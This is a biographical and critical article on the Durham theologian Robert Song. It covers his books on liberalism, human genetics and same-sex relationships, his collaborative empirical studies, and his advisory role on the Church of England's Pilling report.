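# Robert Song: career and writings of a Durham theologian and Christian ethicist

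## Training, posts at Durham and the first book, on liberalism

Robert Song is a theologian and Christian ethicist at Durham University in England, which still listed him as a professor in its Department of Theology and Religion as of April 2026. He has written three books: *Christianity and Liberal Society* (1997), *Human Genetics: Fabricating the Future* (2002) and *Covenant and Calling* (2014), about same-sex relationships. In 2020 and 2021 he published chapters on robots and artificial intelligence.

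Song's field, theological ethics (or Christian ethics), is moral reasoning that starts from Christian beliefs about God, creation and Christ. Much of it relies on a story in four parts. In creation, God makes a good world, including human bodies. In the fall, human beings turn away from God, which damages their desires and institutions as well as their individual acts. In redemption, God acts through the life and death of Christ to put this right. In the resurrection, God raises Christ to a transformed bodily life, which Christians take as the first instance of what God will do for all the dead. A theologian who is asked about altering an embryo or obeying a government will usually ask whether the thing at issue is part of the good creation or a symptom of the fall, and whether the resurrection has changed what people may hope for from it. The answers can differ a good deal from those of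 secular ethics. Song's topics in *Birth, Death, and Everything In-Between*, an episode of the podcast Talking Theology, include whether autonomy is the goal of human flourishing and what the raising of Jesus's body means for the future of other bodies.

### Career and teaching

Song's first degree was in ancient history and philosophy; his staff profile does not name the university. He took his doctorate at Oxford with a thesis called *Some twentieth-century Christian interpretations of liberal political thought* (1990). According to a short biography in *Gender and Career Progression in Theology and Religious Studies* (Guest, Sharma and Song, 2013), he then became Tutor in Ethics at Cranmer Hall, which trains Anglican clergy within St John's College, Durham, and moved to the university's theology department in 1999. An undated Counterbalance page, *Robert Song*, lists him as a lecturer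 there. He was Professor of Theological Ethics by November 2013, but neither the staff profile nor the 2013 biography gives the year of his promotion.

He holds the same title in the university's Centre for Ethics and Law in the Life Sciences (Durham CELLS), which brings theologians together with biologists, lawyers, anthropologists, sociologists and philosophers to work on questions about health, the environment and biotechnology. From 2009 to 2012 Song was President of the Society for the Study of Christian Ethics, and he later advised a Church of England bishops' working group on sexuality.

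Before the genetics book came out, Song taught theology and ethics, social ethics and contemporary theology, and already listed "theology and technology" as a research interest. Durham University's *THEO2381*, the department's current second-year module, shows how wide the field has become. Students draw on the Bible, philosophy and social science to study a few practical issues, which may include the ecological crisis, race, "digital lives" and frailty in old age. The module outline does not name a teacher, so it is evidence about the department more than about Song.

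Song's doctoral supervision is a better guide to his own range. His staff profile lists twenty-one completed research theses for which he was the main supervisor, sixteen of them PhDs. Several are in bioethics, on surrogate motherhood, gene patenting and gene therapy. Anthony Kaniaru asked what profound cognitive impairment implies for the belief that personhood depends on reason. Michael Shafer wrote a theology of sport to assess doping, and Dennis Cheek developed a framework for judging technologies and applied it to intelligent transport systems. Song's current students include one working on ethics in digital environments and another on the Muslim thinker Said Nursi and mental health.

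Song has also co-edited two volumes on the work of Oliver O'Donovan, an Anglican theologian who argued that Christ's resurrection reaffirms the order God gave to creation, and that Christian ethics rests on this. *A Royal Priesthood?* (2002) is a dialogue with O'Donovan about how to use the Bible in ethics and politics. *The Authority of the Gospel* (2015), edited with Waters, is a collection in O'Donovan's honour. O'Donovan connects political authority and the resurrection in one argument, and Song also writes about both subjects.

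### The 2013 report on women in theology

Song has often worked with social scientists. In the 2013 report, he, Mathew Guest and Sonya Sharma wanted to find out how underrepresented women were in their own field, theology and religious studies, at British universities, and why. They collected staff numbers from 41 of the 58 departments or units in the subject, took student numbers from national statistics, and interviewed thirteen academics, most of them women. They chose five other subjects for comparison. The table gives the percentage of students who were women in 2010–11.

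| Subject | First degree | Taught postgraduate | Research postgraduate | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology and religious studies | 60.1 | 41.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 11.1 |
| English | 72.8 | 70.5 | 61.7 | 11.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.5 | 35.8 | 27.2 | 12.3 |
| Chemistry | 42.7 | 41.0 | 39.7 | 3.0 |
| Anthropology | 72.6 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 10.6 |

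The share of women in theology starts fifteen points higher than in philosophy but ends up almost the same. The decline continues among staff, where women held 37% of lectureships and 16% of professorships. In Durham's department they were 16.7% of the staff. These figures cover a single year rather than following the same students over time, so they cannot show how many women left, though a gap this large is hard to explain by changes in intake.

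One explanation Guest and colleagues offer is recruitment. Some departments draw many postgraduates from the United States and South Korea, where churches will pay for a doctorate, and the churches that do tend to favour the authority of men. Across Aberdeen, Durham, Nottingham and St Andrews, women were 19.6% of overseas postgraduates in the subject, against 28.9% nationally. Guest and colleagues chose those four universities on anecdotal evidence, and they acknowledge that Britain has too few theology departments for a proper statistical test. They drew other explanations from interviews, in which women described combative seminars and bullying, in some cases of women who were heads of department. Many interviewees also thought that women in the field tended to lack confidence, and named mentoring and informal support from senior colleagues as helpful. Several singled out systematic theology,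 which sets out Christian doctrine as a connected whole, and one said that a department wanting more women should not advertise it.

The report ends with eleven recommendations, including mentoring for junior staff, a requirement that appointment panels justify any all-male shortlist, and teaching on gender in compulsory first-year modules, since optional courses in feminist theology mostly attract students who already agree. Song then took the findings to the Society for the Study of Theology, the discipline's main British society. Cornwall (2014), a member of its executive committee, recalled that the committee wanted them to have a high profile at the annual conference. A mentoring scheme for women who research religion followed in 2014, as Social Science Space's *Mentoring Plan Aims at Women Theology Researchers* (2014) reported. Five years later the British Academy still found theology's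 academics "ageing and largely male", according to Church Times' *Theology faculties ‘could disappear’ unless more female and ethnic-minority staff are recruited* (2019).

### *Christianity and Liberal Society*

Song's first book is a revised version of the Oxford thesis. (The biography on the Durham profile mistitles the book "Christianity and Contemporary Society"; the profile's list of publications has the right title.) Liberalism here means the political tradition that gives priority to individual freedom, rights and limited government, which includes much of the political right as well as the left. Song opens the thesis with a reason for theologians to care about liberalism: it is the dominant political ideology of the modern world, and "liberal democracy" is the name Western societies most readily give themselves.

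Song distinguishes three kinds of liberalism, a distinction that the theologian Christopher Insole has cited with approval, as First Things' *Liberalism* notes. The constitutional liberalism of John Locke and Immanuel Kant is about legal limits on rulers and the rights of individuals. In Friedrich Hayek's laissez-faire liberalism, the state should leave markets alone. In the welfare liberalism of L. T. Hobhouse, an English social theorist of the early twentieth century, the state should help to provide schooling and a secure income, because legal freedom is worth little to people who lack either. Critics of liberalism have to decide which kind they mean, since a complaint that markets dissolve communities, for example, applies directly to Hayek's version but barely to Hobhouse's.

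After this groundwork, the book devotes a chapter to each of three twentieth-century thinkers, pairing each with a particular part of liberal thought, according to the bookseller Hugendubel's chapter list.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant, comes first, with his criticism of the liberal belief in progress. Many liberals of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought that education and science were making people morally better, and that history itself was moving towards justice. Niebuhr replied that every increase in human power brings a greater capacity for evil as well as good. Knowledge does not remove self-interest, which is at its worst in nations and classes, where individuals can mistake it for loyalty. In Christian terms, believers in progress had forgotten the fall and expected history to bring redemption. Niebuhr still firmly defended democracy, but he gave liberals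 a reason for it that did not depend on progress. He argued that nobody is good enough to hold power unchecked, so elections and divided government are needed.

George Grant, a Canadian philosopher, is the least known of the three and matters most for Song's later work. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in Agenda Bookshop's *Christianity and Liberal Society*, the chapter on Grant is about the threat that technology poses to fundamental liberal values, with the American philosopher John Rawls as their spokesman. Grant thought technology was a way of knowing the world, in which understanding a thing means being able to predict and remake it, rather than a collection of tools that people can use well or badly. To someone who sees nature this way, purposes come only from the human will, and nature contains nothing that people ought to leave alone.

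But liberalism also holds that every person is owed equal justice, including the weak and the inconvenient. Grant asked what could support this claim if human beings are just another part of purposeless nature. In the 1970s Rawls had answered that just principles are those people would agree to if they had to choose without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Grant objected that this explains what equals would agree to but assumes that they are equal. It gives no reason to count someone who cannot yet, or can no longer, take part in agreements. In Grant's view, liberal societies had been relying on moral beliefs inherited from Christianity and Greek philosophy while learning from their science that those beliefs had no basis.

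By the 1990s Rawls no longer claimed any philosophical foundation for his principles of justice. He based them instead on ideas already present in the public culture of democracies, which citizens of different faiths could endorse for their own reasons. A Rawlsian can say that this answers Grant's question, since Christians are free to supply a Christian foundation and atheists to do without one. But it also leaves justice more exposed to changes in the culture, and Grant was worried about just such a change, the spread of technological habits of mind. This seems to be the strongest part of the book's case against liberalism, because it is about whether liberals can keep the values they already hold. It depends on the claim that moral beliefs weaken when people stop accepting their foundations, which is partly historical and can't be settled by philosophical argument alone.

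The discussion of Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic follower of Thomas Aquinas, turns to pluralism, or how people with incompatible beliefs can share a political order. Maritain defended toleration from a definite belief about what a person is, whereas liberals often defend it by arguing that nobody can be certain about the good life. He believed that human beings are made for truth and for God, that no state can bring them there by force, and that families, churches and unions have a life of their own that governments should serve and not absorb. He also held that people who disagree about why human rights exist can still agree on a list of them. That agreement is real but may be fragile, because two parties who accept the same right for opposite reasons will probably disagree about hard cases, which somebody then has to decide.

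The sixth chapter discusses bills of rights and judicial review, the power of courts to test legislation against a higher law. Giving parliament the last word allows a majority to vote away the rights of a minority, but giving it to judges allows a few unelected people to overrule everyone else on questions where citizens reasonably differ. This was under debate in Britain in 1997, a year before the Human Rights Act allowed courts to declare a statute incompatible with human rights but not to strike it down. The earlier chapters support different answers. Maritain's belief in a moral law above the state favours putting some rights beyond the reach of a vote, while Niebuhr's distrust of power applies to judges as much as to politicians. The book concludes that the right Christian stance towards liberalism is "critical but supportive".

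A reader might question the book on two points. First, it treats the failings of liberal societies mainly as failings of thought, and looks for help to theologians more than to anything congregations do. If people become isolated because of how they work and where they live, a better theory will not help them much. The second point is the definition of liberalism. Insole defines political liberalism modestly, as a politics that aims at peaceful coexistence and the protection of individual liberty without enforcing any full account of the good. First Things replies that putting liberty first is already an account of the good, and counts Song and O'Donovan among the theologians who attack definitions of this sort. If that is right, liberal states are less neutral than they suppose. That would not make them wrong, since a state may have good reasons to prefer liberty and can say so openly.

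### What liberalism got right

More than twenty years later, when Christian political thinkers had become much more hostile to liberalism, Song returned to the subject in a review of *The Politics of Virtue* (2016) by John Milbank and Adrian Pabst. Milbank's earlier *Theology and Social Theory* (1990) had been very influential in the field. The first half of the review, *Against Agonistic Liberalism* (Song, 2019), mostly summarizes Milbank and Pabst's position.

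Milbank and Pabst hold that all liberalism has a single core. They trace it to late medieval theologians who began to treat God's action and human action as rivals, which left ordinary human life empty of grace. In their account, Thomas Hobbes completed the change in the seventeenth century by describing the natural human condition as a war of all against all, which only a sovereign can stop. Market liberals on the right continue this war as economic competition, while liberals on the left use the state to free individual desires from social custom. Milbank and Pabst argue that both weaken the associations that stand between the individual and the state. They would replace capitalism with a "civil economy", an idea taken from the eighteenth-century Italian economist Antonio Genovesi, in which contracts are supposed to express goodwill as well as self-interest. They favour just wages, local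 banks and much wider ownership of capital.

Song admires Milbank and Pabst's work and is exasperated by it in about equal measure. He thinks they correctly identify an assumption of violence at the heart of modern thought, but he finds their treatment relentless. They present Locke as an ally of Hobbes without mentioning historians who think Locke regarded Hobbes with horror, and they dismiss the suggestion that there are several liberalisms, on which Song's own threefold distinction of 1997 depends. They also explain away exceptions. Having credited the Renaissance with the quality of Italian cars and food, they account for good American products by proposing that parts of the Middle Ages and Renaissance survive in the United States. Song complains that their "post-liberal" society turns out to be pre-liberal, because they do not believe anyone could have learned anything from liberalism.

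He disagrees on theological grounds. Augustine taught that every period of history after Christ stands at the same distance from God. If so, no century is the standard for the rest, and any age may notice some part of the good that others have missed. In the liberal period, Song argues, people learned to look at power from the standpoint of those it excludes. He calls this a gain, though he grants that the politics of race, gender and sexuality can be needlessly combative. In Song's view, Milbank and Pabst mention prejudice against women and minorities only as a concession, and this weakens their proposals. They want a society built on close associations, but such groups often hold together by agreeing on whom to exclude. The academics whom Song and his colleagues had interviewed six years earlier described something similar in theology departments.

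He also credits liberals with a proper fear of authoritarian rule, and he wants to keep the idea that people should recognise one another as equals, which feudal societies lacked. He hopes for a "post-liberal socialism" in the tradition of John Ruskin, R. H. Tawney and Dorothy L. Sayers, with trust in place of impersonal contract. He leaves open the possibility that Christian theology gives the best account of equality and freedom. A liberal could reply that Christian societies had that theology for many centuries and were slow to draw these conclusions from it. Song could accept some of this, since he already says that Christians had things to learn from the liberal age, but a review of a few pages has no room to explain why they learned them so late. He goes further than the 1997 book on one point, writing that people who want to change a society's deepest assumptions have to change its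 practices as well as reinterpret them.

### From liberal theory to technology

On his Durham profile, Song describes an underlying theme of the first book as the connection between "certain styles of liberal theorizing and technological modes of thought". Grant's argument suggests that the connection lies in how both treat goals. Some liberal theorists begin with individuals, take their preferences as given, and ask which rules would best allow everyone to pursue them. An engineer with a material and a specification works in much the same way. In both cases the goals come from whoever is choosing, and the material has no purposes of its own that could count against them.

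The word "certain" limits the claim, which fits theories that build everything from individual choice much better than it fits Kant, for whom persons have a dignity that nobody's preferences can override. Where the claim does apply, a society that reasons this way can ask whether a new technology harmed anyone and whether everyone consented, but it will struggle to say what is wrong with a practice that passes both tests. Song next took up reproductive and genetic technologies, which raise this difficulty directly because people propose to use them to remake the human body.

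## Genetics, medicine and human enhancement

Song presents his work on bioethics as a continuation of his first book. On his Durham University profile, he traces modern attitudes to the body to the seventeenth century, when European thinkers turned away from theology and Aristotle in their study of nature. Aristotle taught that natural things have purposes of their own, so a body can do well or badly by its own standard. Without this belief, the body becomes part of the purposeless nature that Grant described, and its owner may have it altered for any purpose.

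Bioethicists usually start with a case and ask whether a doctor may treat a particular patient in a particular way. Song prefers to start with what people hope to achieve with a technology, partly because cases that look unrelated may belong to one long development. He also thinks the two leading secular approaches, the Kantian one based on duty and the utilitarian one based on consequences, inherit the assumptions of the seventeenth century, so people who use them cannot easily see what those assumptions left out. He suspects that some apparently secular projects involve religious hopes. He called a 2003 chapter "The Human Genome Project as Soteriological Project", soteriology being the part of theology that deals with salvation.

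Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, had a similar worry about the language of liberal societies. In a passage quoted in ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), an Australian discussion paper on transhumanism, he says that people uneasy about genetic engineering turn first to the language of autonomy, fairness and rights, and that this language does not equip them for the hardest questions.

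Starting with aims has drawbacks. A couple who must decide this month whether to have an embryo tested will get little help from the history of ideas. People also use technologies for reasons their inventors never had, so a suspect aim does not make every use wrong. Song's approach seems better suited to deciding what research a society should fund, since people are arguing about the aims in that case.

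### The Baconian project

Song's *Human Genetics* (2002) is a 143-page book with a glossary for readers without a scientific background. In it, he criticises bioethicists who apply a fixed set of principles to each new procedure while ignoring commercial pressure and the expectations of doctors and patients. He calls the rush to comment on every breakthrough "ambulance work". CBC Network, an American bioethics organisation, gave the book a warm and detailed review.

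Song takes his account of medicine's aims from the American theologian Gerald McKenny, who described a "Baconian project", named after the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626), to eliminate suffering and expand choice. Song does not want doctors to stop relieving pain, but he objects that neither aim has a limit. If all suffering is pointless and more choice is always better, nobody can say which pains a person might have reason to bear, or which choices are worth having. Song thinks the worst result is that people become alienated from their own bodies. They come to see the self as what chooses and the body as something it owns and manages, often with disappointment.

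He contrasts this with the Christian story of creation, fall and redemption. Christians should heal the sick, but they also believe that some good can come of suffering, and after the fall they have to live with the tension between the two. The claim about suffering is open to abuse, because healthy people can too easily find meaning in somebody else's pain. It is safer for patients to say it about their own illness than for a theologian or a health service to offer it as advice.

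Song then examines the cultural trends behind three procedures. In pre-implantation diagnosis, doctors test embryos in the laboratory and transfer to the womb only those without a particular genetic condition. This appears to serve both Baconian aims, since it prevents a disease and gives parents a choice. But it cures nobody, and the embryo that would have had the disease is usually discarded, so "eliminating suffering" is a less simple description than it first seemed. Reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person, mostly serves the aim of expanding choice. Researchers take stem cells from embryos, which destroys the embryos, in the hope of treating serious diseases.

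Song spoke at a colloquy on stem cells, which Counterbalance recorded, and wrote two chapters on the status of the embryo. The first, in 2002, discusses the philosophers Paul Ricoeur and Ronald Dworkin on the sanctity of life. The title of the second, in 2003, states an argument that anyone willing to kill what may, for all they know, be a person is willing to kill a person. The usual comparison is with a hunter who fires into a moving bush without checking whether a deer or a man is behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the hunter could go and look, whereas people who disagree about embryos mostly agree on the biology, and examining the embryo further won't tell them whether it counts as a person. People also accept a small risk of killing someone whenever they drive. So the argument persuades only those who already think the chance that an embryo is a person is fairly high, or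 that this kind of risk is never worth taking.

### Two communities and an insurance policy

To explore questions of justice, Song asks readers to imagine one community that values individual autonomy above everything and another that values solidarity. He considers how each would approach behavioural genetics, insurance and gene patents.

Insurance shows the difference best. Suppose a hundred people buy cover, and one of them carries a gene that will lead to £100,000 of care. If nobody knows who it is, each pays about £1,000. If the insurer can test everyone, the carrier faces a bill near £100,000 and the rest pay almost nothing. The autonomous community sees this as discrimination and gives people a right to keep their results private. But if people can still test themselves, the ninety-nine without the gene have a reason to leave, and the premium rises for whoever remains. A right to privacy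 therefore cannot hold the pool together without some commitment by the lucky to keep paying for the unlucky.

The community of solidarity starts from that commitment. Song accepts that fears of discrimination are valid, but he thinks they reflect an individualism that overlooks the community's part in helping members with their burdens. The New Testament tells Christians to bear one another's burdens and to support widows and orphans. Song wants churches to live this way as a witness to others, without expecting to build a utopia.

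A secular social democrat could agree with nearly all of this, and a tax-funded health service already works on similar lines. But a community that shares the cost of illness has a financial interest in its members' genes, and could start pressing couples to take genetic tests and to avoid having disabled children. Solidarity alone does not answer this danger, so Song would have to rely on his further claim that God's love goes first to the marginalized and the suffering.

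Song is less persuasive on patents. His main objection is that patenting a gene means patenting life itself, but a gene patent typically covers an isolated sequence and its uses, not a living creature. The stronger objection is about who can afford the resulting tests. This is closer to his position on behavioural genetics, where he thinks worries about free will matter less than worries about fair distribution and the common good.

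### Recognising limits or transcending them

Enhancement means changing a body or mind beyond what treating illness requires. Song approaches it through the transformed body of the resurrection. The resurrected body is still a body, so Christians cannot regard bodies as disposable. It is also God's gift, so they need not expect perfection from their present bodies. Song also takes it as a reminder that limits are part of being human. He proposes asking, before any change to a person's genes, whether the change would "symbolize a recognition of human limits" or be an effort to go beyond them.

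Song's question is easy to answer for gene therapy that treats severe combined immunodeficiency. Babies with this condition have almost no working immune system, and most die very young without treatment. For some forms of the disease, doctors can remove cells from the child's bone marrow, add a working copy of the faulty gene and put the cells back. A child who recovers will still catch colds, grow old and die, so the treatment gives the child an ordinary human life with its ordinary limits.

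If a genetic change sharpened the memory of healthy adults, they would remember more than people do now, which looks like transcending a limit. But they would still forget things, and people have used notebooks to extend their memories for centuries. The word "symbolize" makes the case harder because it directs attention to what the change means, which may differ between a nurse who wants to make fewer mistakes and a parent who can't bear to have an average child. Here the question can start a useful discussion but doesn't settle the case, so it works better as what the review calls a "diagnostic question" than as a rule for regulators.

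Starting from the resurrection also raises a difficulty, because Christians believe it will free people from death, the most obvious human limit. Gilbert Meilaender, an American Lutheran, raises this in *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption*, published in The New Atlantis. He finds Sandel's and the US President's Council on Bioethics' reasons for hesitating over enhancement useful, but adds that the full story of redemption points to a future that does more than endorse them. Song can reply that resurrection is a gift from God, whereas technology is something people make for themselves, but this doesn't explain which limits people should leave alone in the meantime. In *Biotechnology, Human Nature, and Christian Ethics* (2018), McKenny asks whether people should learn to live well with their vulnerabilities or overcome as many as they can, and says that the real problem is to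 do justice to both.

CBC Network's reviewer regrets only that Scripture hardly appears in *Human Genetics*. The reviewer attributes this to the number of topics in so short a book, but notes that Song, who criticises others for applying principles to problems, might seem to be doing the same with the theme of redemption. The criticism is fair. Without particular texts, "creation and redemption" can become a principle like any other, and readers cannot check whether the Bible supports Song's use of it.

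"Knowing There Is No God, Still We Should Not Play God?", Song's 2006 article, discusses *The Future of Human Nature*, in which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas looked for limits on genetic design without relying on God. Habermas argued that people whose parents had designed their genes might no longer see their lives as their own, or themselves as their parents' equals.

### The church as a body

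Five years after the book, Song (2007) returned to the line between treatment and enhancement in *Genetic manipulation and the body of Christ*. He argues that attempts to draw this line have failed because people assume that "the body" means a single physical and mental organism that they can examine by itself. In a familiar example, two boys will both grow up to be very short, one because he lacks growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. A doctor can call the first boy ill and the second healthy, but both will have the same trouble reaching shelves and dealing with bullies. Their bodies alone don't explain why only the first should have the hormone.

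Song proposes to begin instead with the church, which the New Testament calls the body of Christ, and he treats this body as the key to understanding individual bodies. Features of the church's life together can then supply criteria for accepting or rejecting a genetic intervention. One criterion might draw on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where he says that the parts of the body that seem weaker are indispensable, and that God has given greater honour to the parts that lacked it. Christians who lived by this would ask whether an intervention helps someone take part in a common life, or whether people want it because they rank one another by height, looks or intelligence. They might give the hormone to both boys or to neither, and they would certainly want to do something about the bullying.

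He contrasts this with what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls the reflexive project of the self. Giddens thinks that modern people no longer inherit a fixed identity, so they have to keep constructing one, partly by working on their bodies. In church, by contrast, Christians receive an identity with other people and learn together how to regard their bodies.

This argument gives people outside the church no criteria they have reason to accept, and a government could not base a law on it without asking citizens to accept Christian doctrine. But anyone can use its idea that nobody comes to medical technology with an unformed body and a free choice, because advertising, sport and clinics have already shaped what people want. An atheist, for example, can ask where a wish for a different body came from and whether it would last among better influences. In *Incarnation, Posthumanism and Performative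 Anthropology*, Burdett similarly argues that posthumanist practices train people to value patterns of information above material bodies, and that Christians should compare practices as well as beliefs.

In a 2013 article on Body Integrity Identity Disorder and the ethics of mutilation, Song discussed a very hard case for any such criteria. People with this condition feel that a healthy limb does not belong to them, and some want a surgeon to amputate it. Amputation might relieve their suffering and would respect their choice, so it seems to be good medicine by the two Baconian aims, and anyone who objects to it needs some account of what bodies are for.

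### Barth, Bonhoeffer and living for ever

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. According to ISCAST, their hopes include much longer lives, greater intelligence and uploading the mind to a computer. Some Christians share part of this programme, believing that God works through technology as well as evolution.

Song's *Technological Immortalization and Original Mortality* (2016) approaches immortality projects through the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth and what its subtitle calls "the celebration of finitude", meaning the limits of human life, above all that it ends. "Original mortality" is a play on original sin, and it points to an old dispute, described in Radner's *Mortality*, over whether people die because God made them mortal or because of the fall. Radner explains that before modern times Christians tended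 to hold the two answers together. The answer affects what Christians should think of immortality projects. A scientist trying to abolish death could be doing what doctors do when they fight disease if death came only with the fall, but is trying to undo part of creation if God made people mortal.

Barth gave the second answer, and Mawson (2018) explains his reasoning in *Theological Anthropology and Extending Life*. For Barth, God gives each person an "allotted time", and this limit is part of what makes people dependent on God and on one another. Since the fall, people have experienced the limit only as something that stands against them. In Christ, God took on a limited human lifetime, and Christians who look to him can see their own limited time as a gift again. Mawson names Song and McKenny among the ethicists who follow Barth and conclude that Christians should resist radical life extension,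 or at least not actively pursue it.

This argument works better against living for ever than against living to 150, which would still be a finite life. It also does not account well for early death. Few parents could accept that a child who died at five had simply used up an allotted time, and Paul calls death an enemy. Nathan Hitchcock raises a related objection in a book on Barth and the resurrection. According to a review of the book, Princeton Theological Seminary's *Karl Barth and the Resurrection of the Flesh*, Hitchcock questions Barth's picture of death as God's servant and thinks Barth fails to preserve the bodily character of a human life in eternity. If Hitchcock is right, Song cannot easily rely on Barth, because Song's 2002 book depends on a fully bodily resurrection.

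Mawson compares Barth with Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German Lutheran theologian, whose *Creation and Fall* (1933) is more pessimistic about what people can now accept. In Genesis, God warns Adam that he will die if he eats from the tree, and the serpent promises Eve that they will not die. Bonhoeffer thinks that fallen people live between these two statements. They have forgotten that their time is a gift, and life itself has become a burden that they cannot put down. The harder they try to get more of it, the more death traps them. Bonhoeffer holds that Christ meets them inside this contradiction, on the cross.

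Mawson concludes that Bonhoeffer gives Christians less help than Barth in resisting life extension, because he is less hopeful that they can embrace their limits. But Bonhoeffer better explains why people want life extension so badly. Song, who published a chapter on Bonhoeffer and biotechnology in 2010, could use Barth's account of how Christians should think about death along with Bonhoeffer's more realistic view of how hard they will find it.

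### Clinicians, patients and congregations

Song says on his profile that he has never separated his theology from "attention to social and empirical context", and he has worked on several studies with clinicians and social scientists.

The earliest of these, *A profile of the belief system and attitudes to end-of-life decisions* (Pugh, Song and colleagues, 2009), reports a questionnaire sent to all the senior clinicians at one hospital in north-east England. Replies came from roughly 77 of 119 consultants (65%), 24 of 36 nurse key workers (67%) and 18 of 44 specialist registrars (41%). Consultants were more likely than nurses to continue giving fluids to dying patients and less willing to withdraw treatment. Nurses had more sympathy for physician-assisted suicide in cases of unbearable suffering. Studies abroad had found that doctors' religious beliefs influence such decisions, but Pugh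 and colleagues found no overall effect of consultants' beliefs on their attitudes to assisted suicide or to withdrawing life support. With about 77 consultants from one hospital, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The project closest to Song's own arguments ran from 2011 to 2014, with funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. In *Experiences of faith group members using new reproductive and genetic technologies*, Scully, Banks and colleagues (2016) report 16 interviews with 19 people. Thirteen of the interviews were with Christians and three with Muslims; twelve were about infertility and four about genetic testing. The team also ran 18 discussion groups for 102 people without direct experience, 56 of them Christian and 46 Muslim.

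In 14 of the 16 interviews, people described clinics as insensitive to faith, uncomprehending or occasionally hostile. One Catholic woman told an embryologist that she was struggling morally with how many embryos to thaw, and left feeling she was in the wrong clinic. She still wanted the treatment and had hoped for help thinking it through. Of the seven Catholics, four went against their church's teaching. Scully and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that people with bad experiences may have been keener to volunteer. They recommend training staff and chaplains, and making it clearer to patients that they may raise questions of faith.

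Churches and mosques did little better. Interviewees struggled to find out what their religion taught, and one said that her minister was wise but "out of his depth" when she asked about sperm donation. *Faithful judgements*, the project page by Scully, Banks and colleagues, adds that congregations rarely discussed infertility or genetic conditions, and that people who drew on Scripture seldom cited specific texts. These findings sit awkwardly with Song's 2007 argument that life in the church forms Christians' understanding of their bodies. Many of these believers had made one of the most serious decisions about their bodies more or less alone, often with help from the internet. Song could reply that he was describing what the church ought to be, but criteria drawn from the church's common life are of little use to a couple whose church never talks about the subject.

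The third study is about psychiatrists, some of whom want to bring spirituality into treatment, while others fear that doctors will impose their beliefs on vulnerable patients. For *Psychiatrists’ attitudes to professional boundaries concerning spirituality and religion* (2024), Poole, Cook and colleagues presented three stories to 80 people at a 2015 conference workshop, 68 of whom handed in written reactions. Song was one of four researchers, two Christians and two atheists, who independently judged whether each respondent saw a breach of professional boundaries. At least three of the four agreed on 176 of 202 responses, and the table gives the main counts for these.

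| Story | Definite breach | Possible breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior psychiatrist reads the Bible with an in-patient | 19 | 28 | 8 |
| Staff remove the Bible of a woman whose delusions stop her eating, on the advice of her priest and family | 5 | 14 | 36 |
| A psychiatrist speaks to a dead friend whose presence the patient senses, and sends her towards "the light" | 32 | 9 | 12 |

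Participants agreed that psychiatrists should not try to convert patients, but disagreed about what counts as trying. Many cared more about whether the patient got better than about any principle, and few mentioned their own beliefs. They had chosen to attend a session on religion, so they may not be typical of psychiatrists. They also decided whether to hand in their answers only after a group discussion, which may have discouraged people with unpopular views from doing so.

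### The unpublished book on cosmetic surgery

According to his profile, Song is writing another book, provisionally titled *Heavenly Bodies*, on cosmetic surgery and the posthuman body. He chose the subject because debates about enhancement are mostly about technologies that do not exist yet, whereas surgeons have long been altering healthy bodies and researchers can study the results, such as whether a free choice becomes an expectation once enough people have made it. The comparison has limits because, unlike a facelift that an adult consents to, a genetic change to an embryo could pass to descendants who never agreed to it.

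The book is not in Song's list of publications, which runs to 2024. *Heavenly Bodies*, which covers Christian ideas of embodiment and the gaze, is a different book, by the theologian Sigurdson. The book Song did finish, in 2014, grew out of his work with the Church of England bishops' group on sexuality.

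## Same-sex relationships and the Church of England

### The Pilling Group

In July 2011 the Church of England's House of Bishops announced that it would draw together the Church's work on human sexuality and propose how Anglicans should continue to discuss it. The bishops gave the task to a group of four bishops and a retired civil servant, Sir Joseph Pilling, who chaired it. According to the *Report of the House of Bishops Working Group on human sexuality* (2013), they wanted a review of existing studies, advice on how to shape the debate, and a draft consultation document, rather than a new doctrine.

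Song was one of three advisers; the others were Jessica Martin, a priest, and Rachel Treweek, then an archdeacon. They took a full part from the second meeting, and the members asked them to sign the report. Two staff members drafted most of it, so Song's signature shows that he supported the recommendations, but not that he wrote any particular passage.

The group met fifteen times and heard witnesses at five meetings. Its members also held ten private meetings around the country, attending in ones and twos, sometimes in people's homes. They met gay, lesbian and transgender people, and a married man who resisted his attraction to men because of how he read the Bible. They heard that the Church's teaching put outsiders off, but also that Christians who relied on it to resist temptation would feel betrayed if the Church relaxed it. Several members were impressed by the quality of the relationships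 they saw.

In November 2013 the group made 18 recommendations, the main one being that the Church hold "facilitated conversations" across its membership for about two years. It called on the Church to repent of homophobia, but added that stating the traditional teaching is not homophobic in itself. The most disputed proposal was that a priest could mark a permanent same-sex relationship in a public service if the parish council agreed. No priest would have to do so, and some members would not extend the idea to same-sex marriage, which Parliament had just legalised. The group proposed no change to the teaching on sexual conduct. It called the services a "pastoral accommodation" and advised the Church not to authorise a liturgy for them.

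Keith Sinclair, the Bishop of Birkenhead, wrote a long dissent. He argued that the Church declares its beliefs through its services, so it cannot publicly celebrate a kind of relationship that its teaching rejects, however loving the couple. He also pointed out that the proposal left unclear whether the couple would be celibate. Sinclair had found a real gap, because an exception to a rule needs a reason and the majority had not agreed on what God might intend such relationships to be.

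In a statement released by the Church of England (2013), the archbishops stressed that the report was not a new policy. The bishops then accepted the proposal for conversations. Song's book came out the following year, before the conversations had properly begun, and offers the kind of theological account that the report lacked.

### From creation to covenant partnership

Song (2014) wrote *Covenant and Calling*, a book of just over 100 pages, for a public debate and deliberately kept the scholarship light. In the preface, he rejects three common arguments for same-sex relationships: that experience ranks above Scripture, that the Church should change its ethics to keep up with society, and that the difference between male and female bodies is unimportant. Song thinks that modern Christians who call a person's sex immaterial come close to the mistake of the docetists in the early church,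 who held that Christ only seemed to have a body. In his work on genetics, he had similarly criticised people who see the body as something they merely own.

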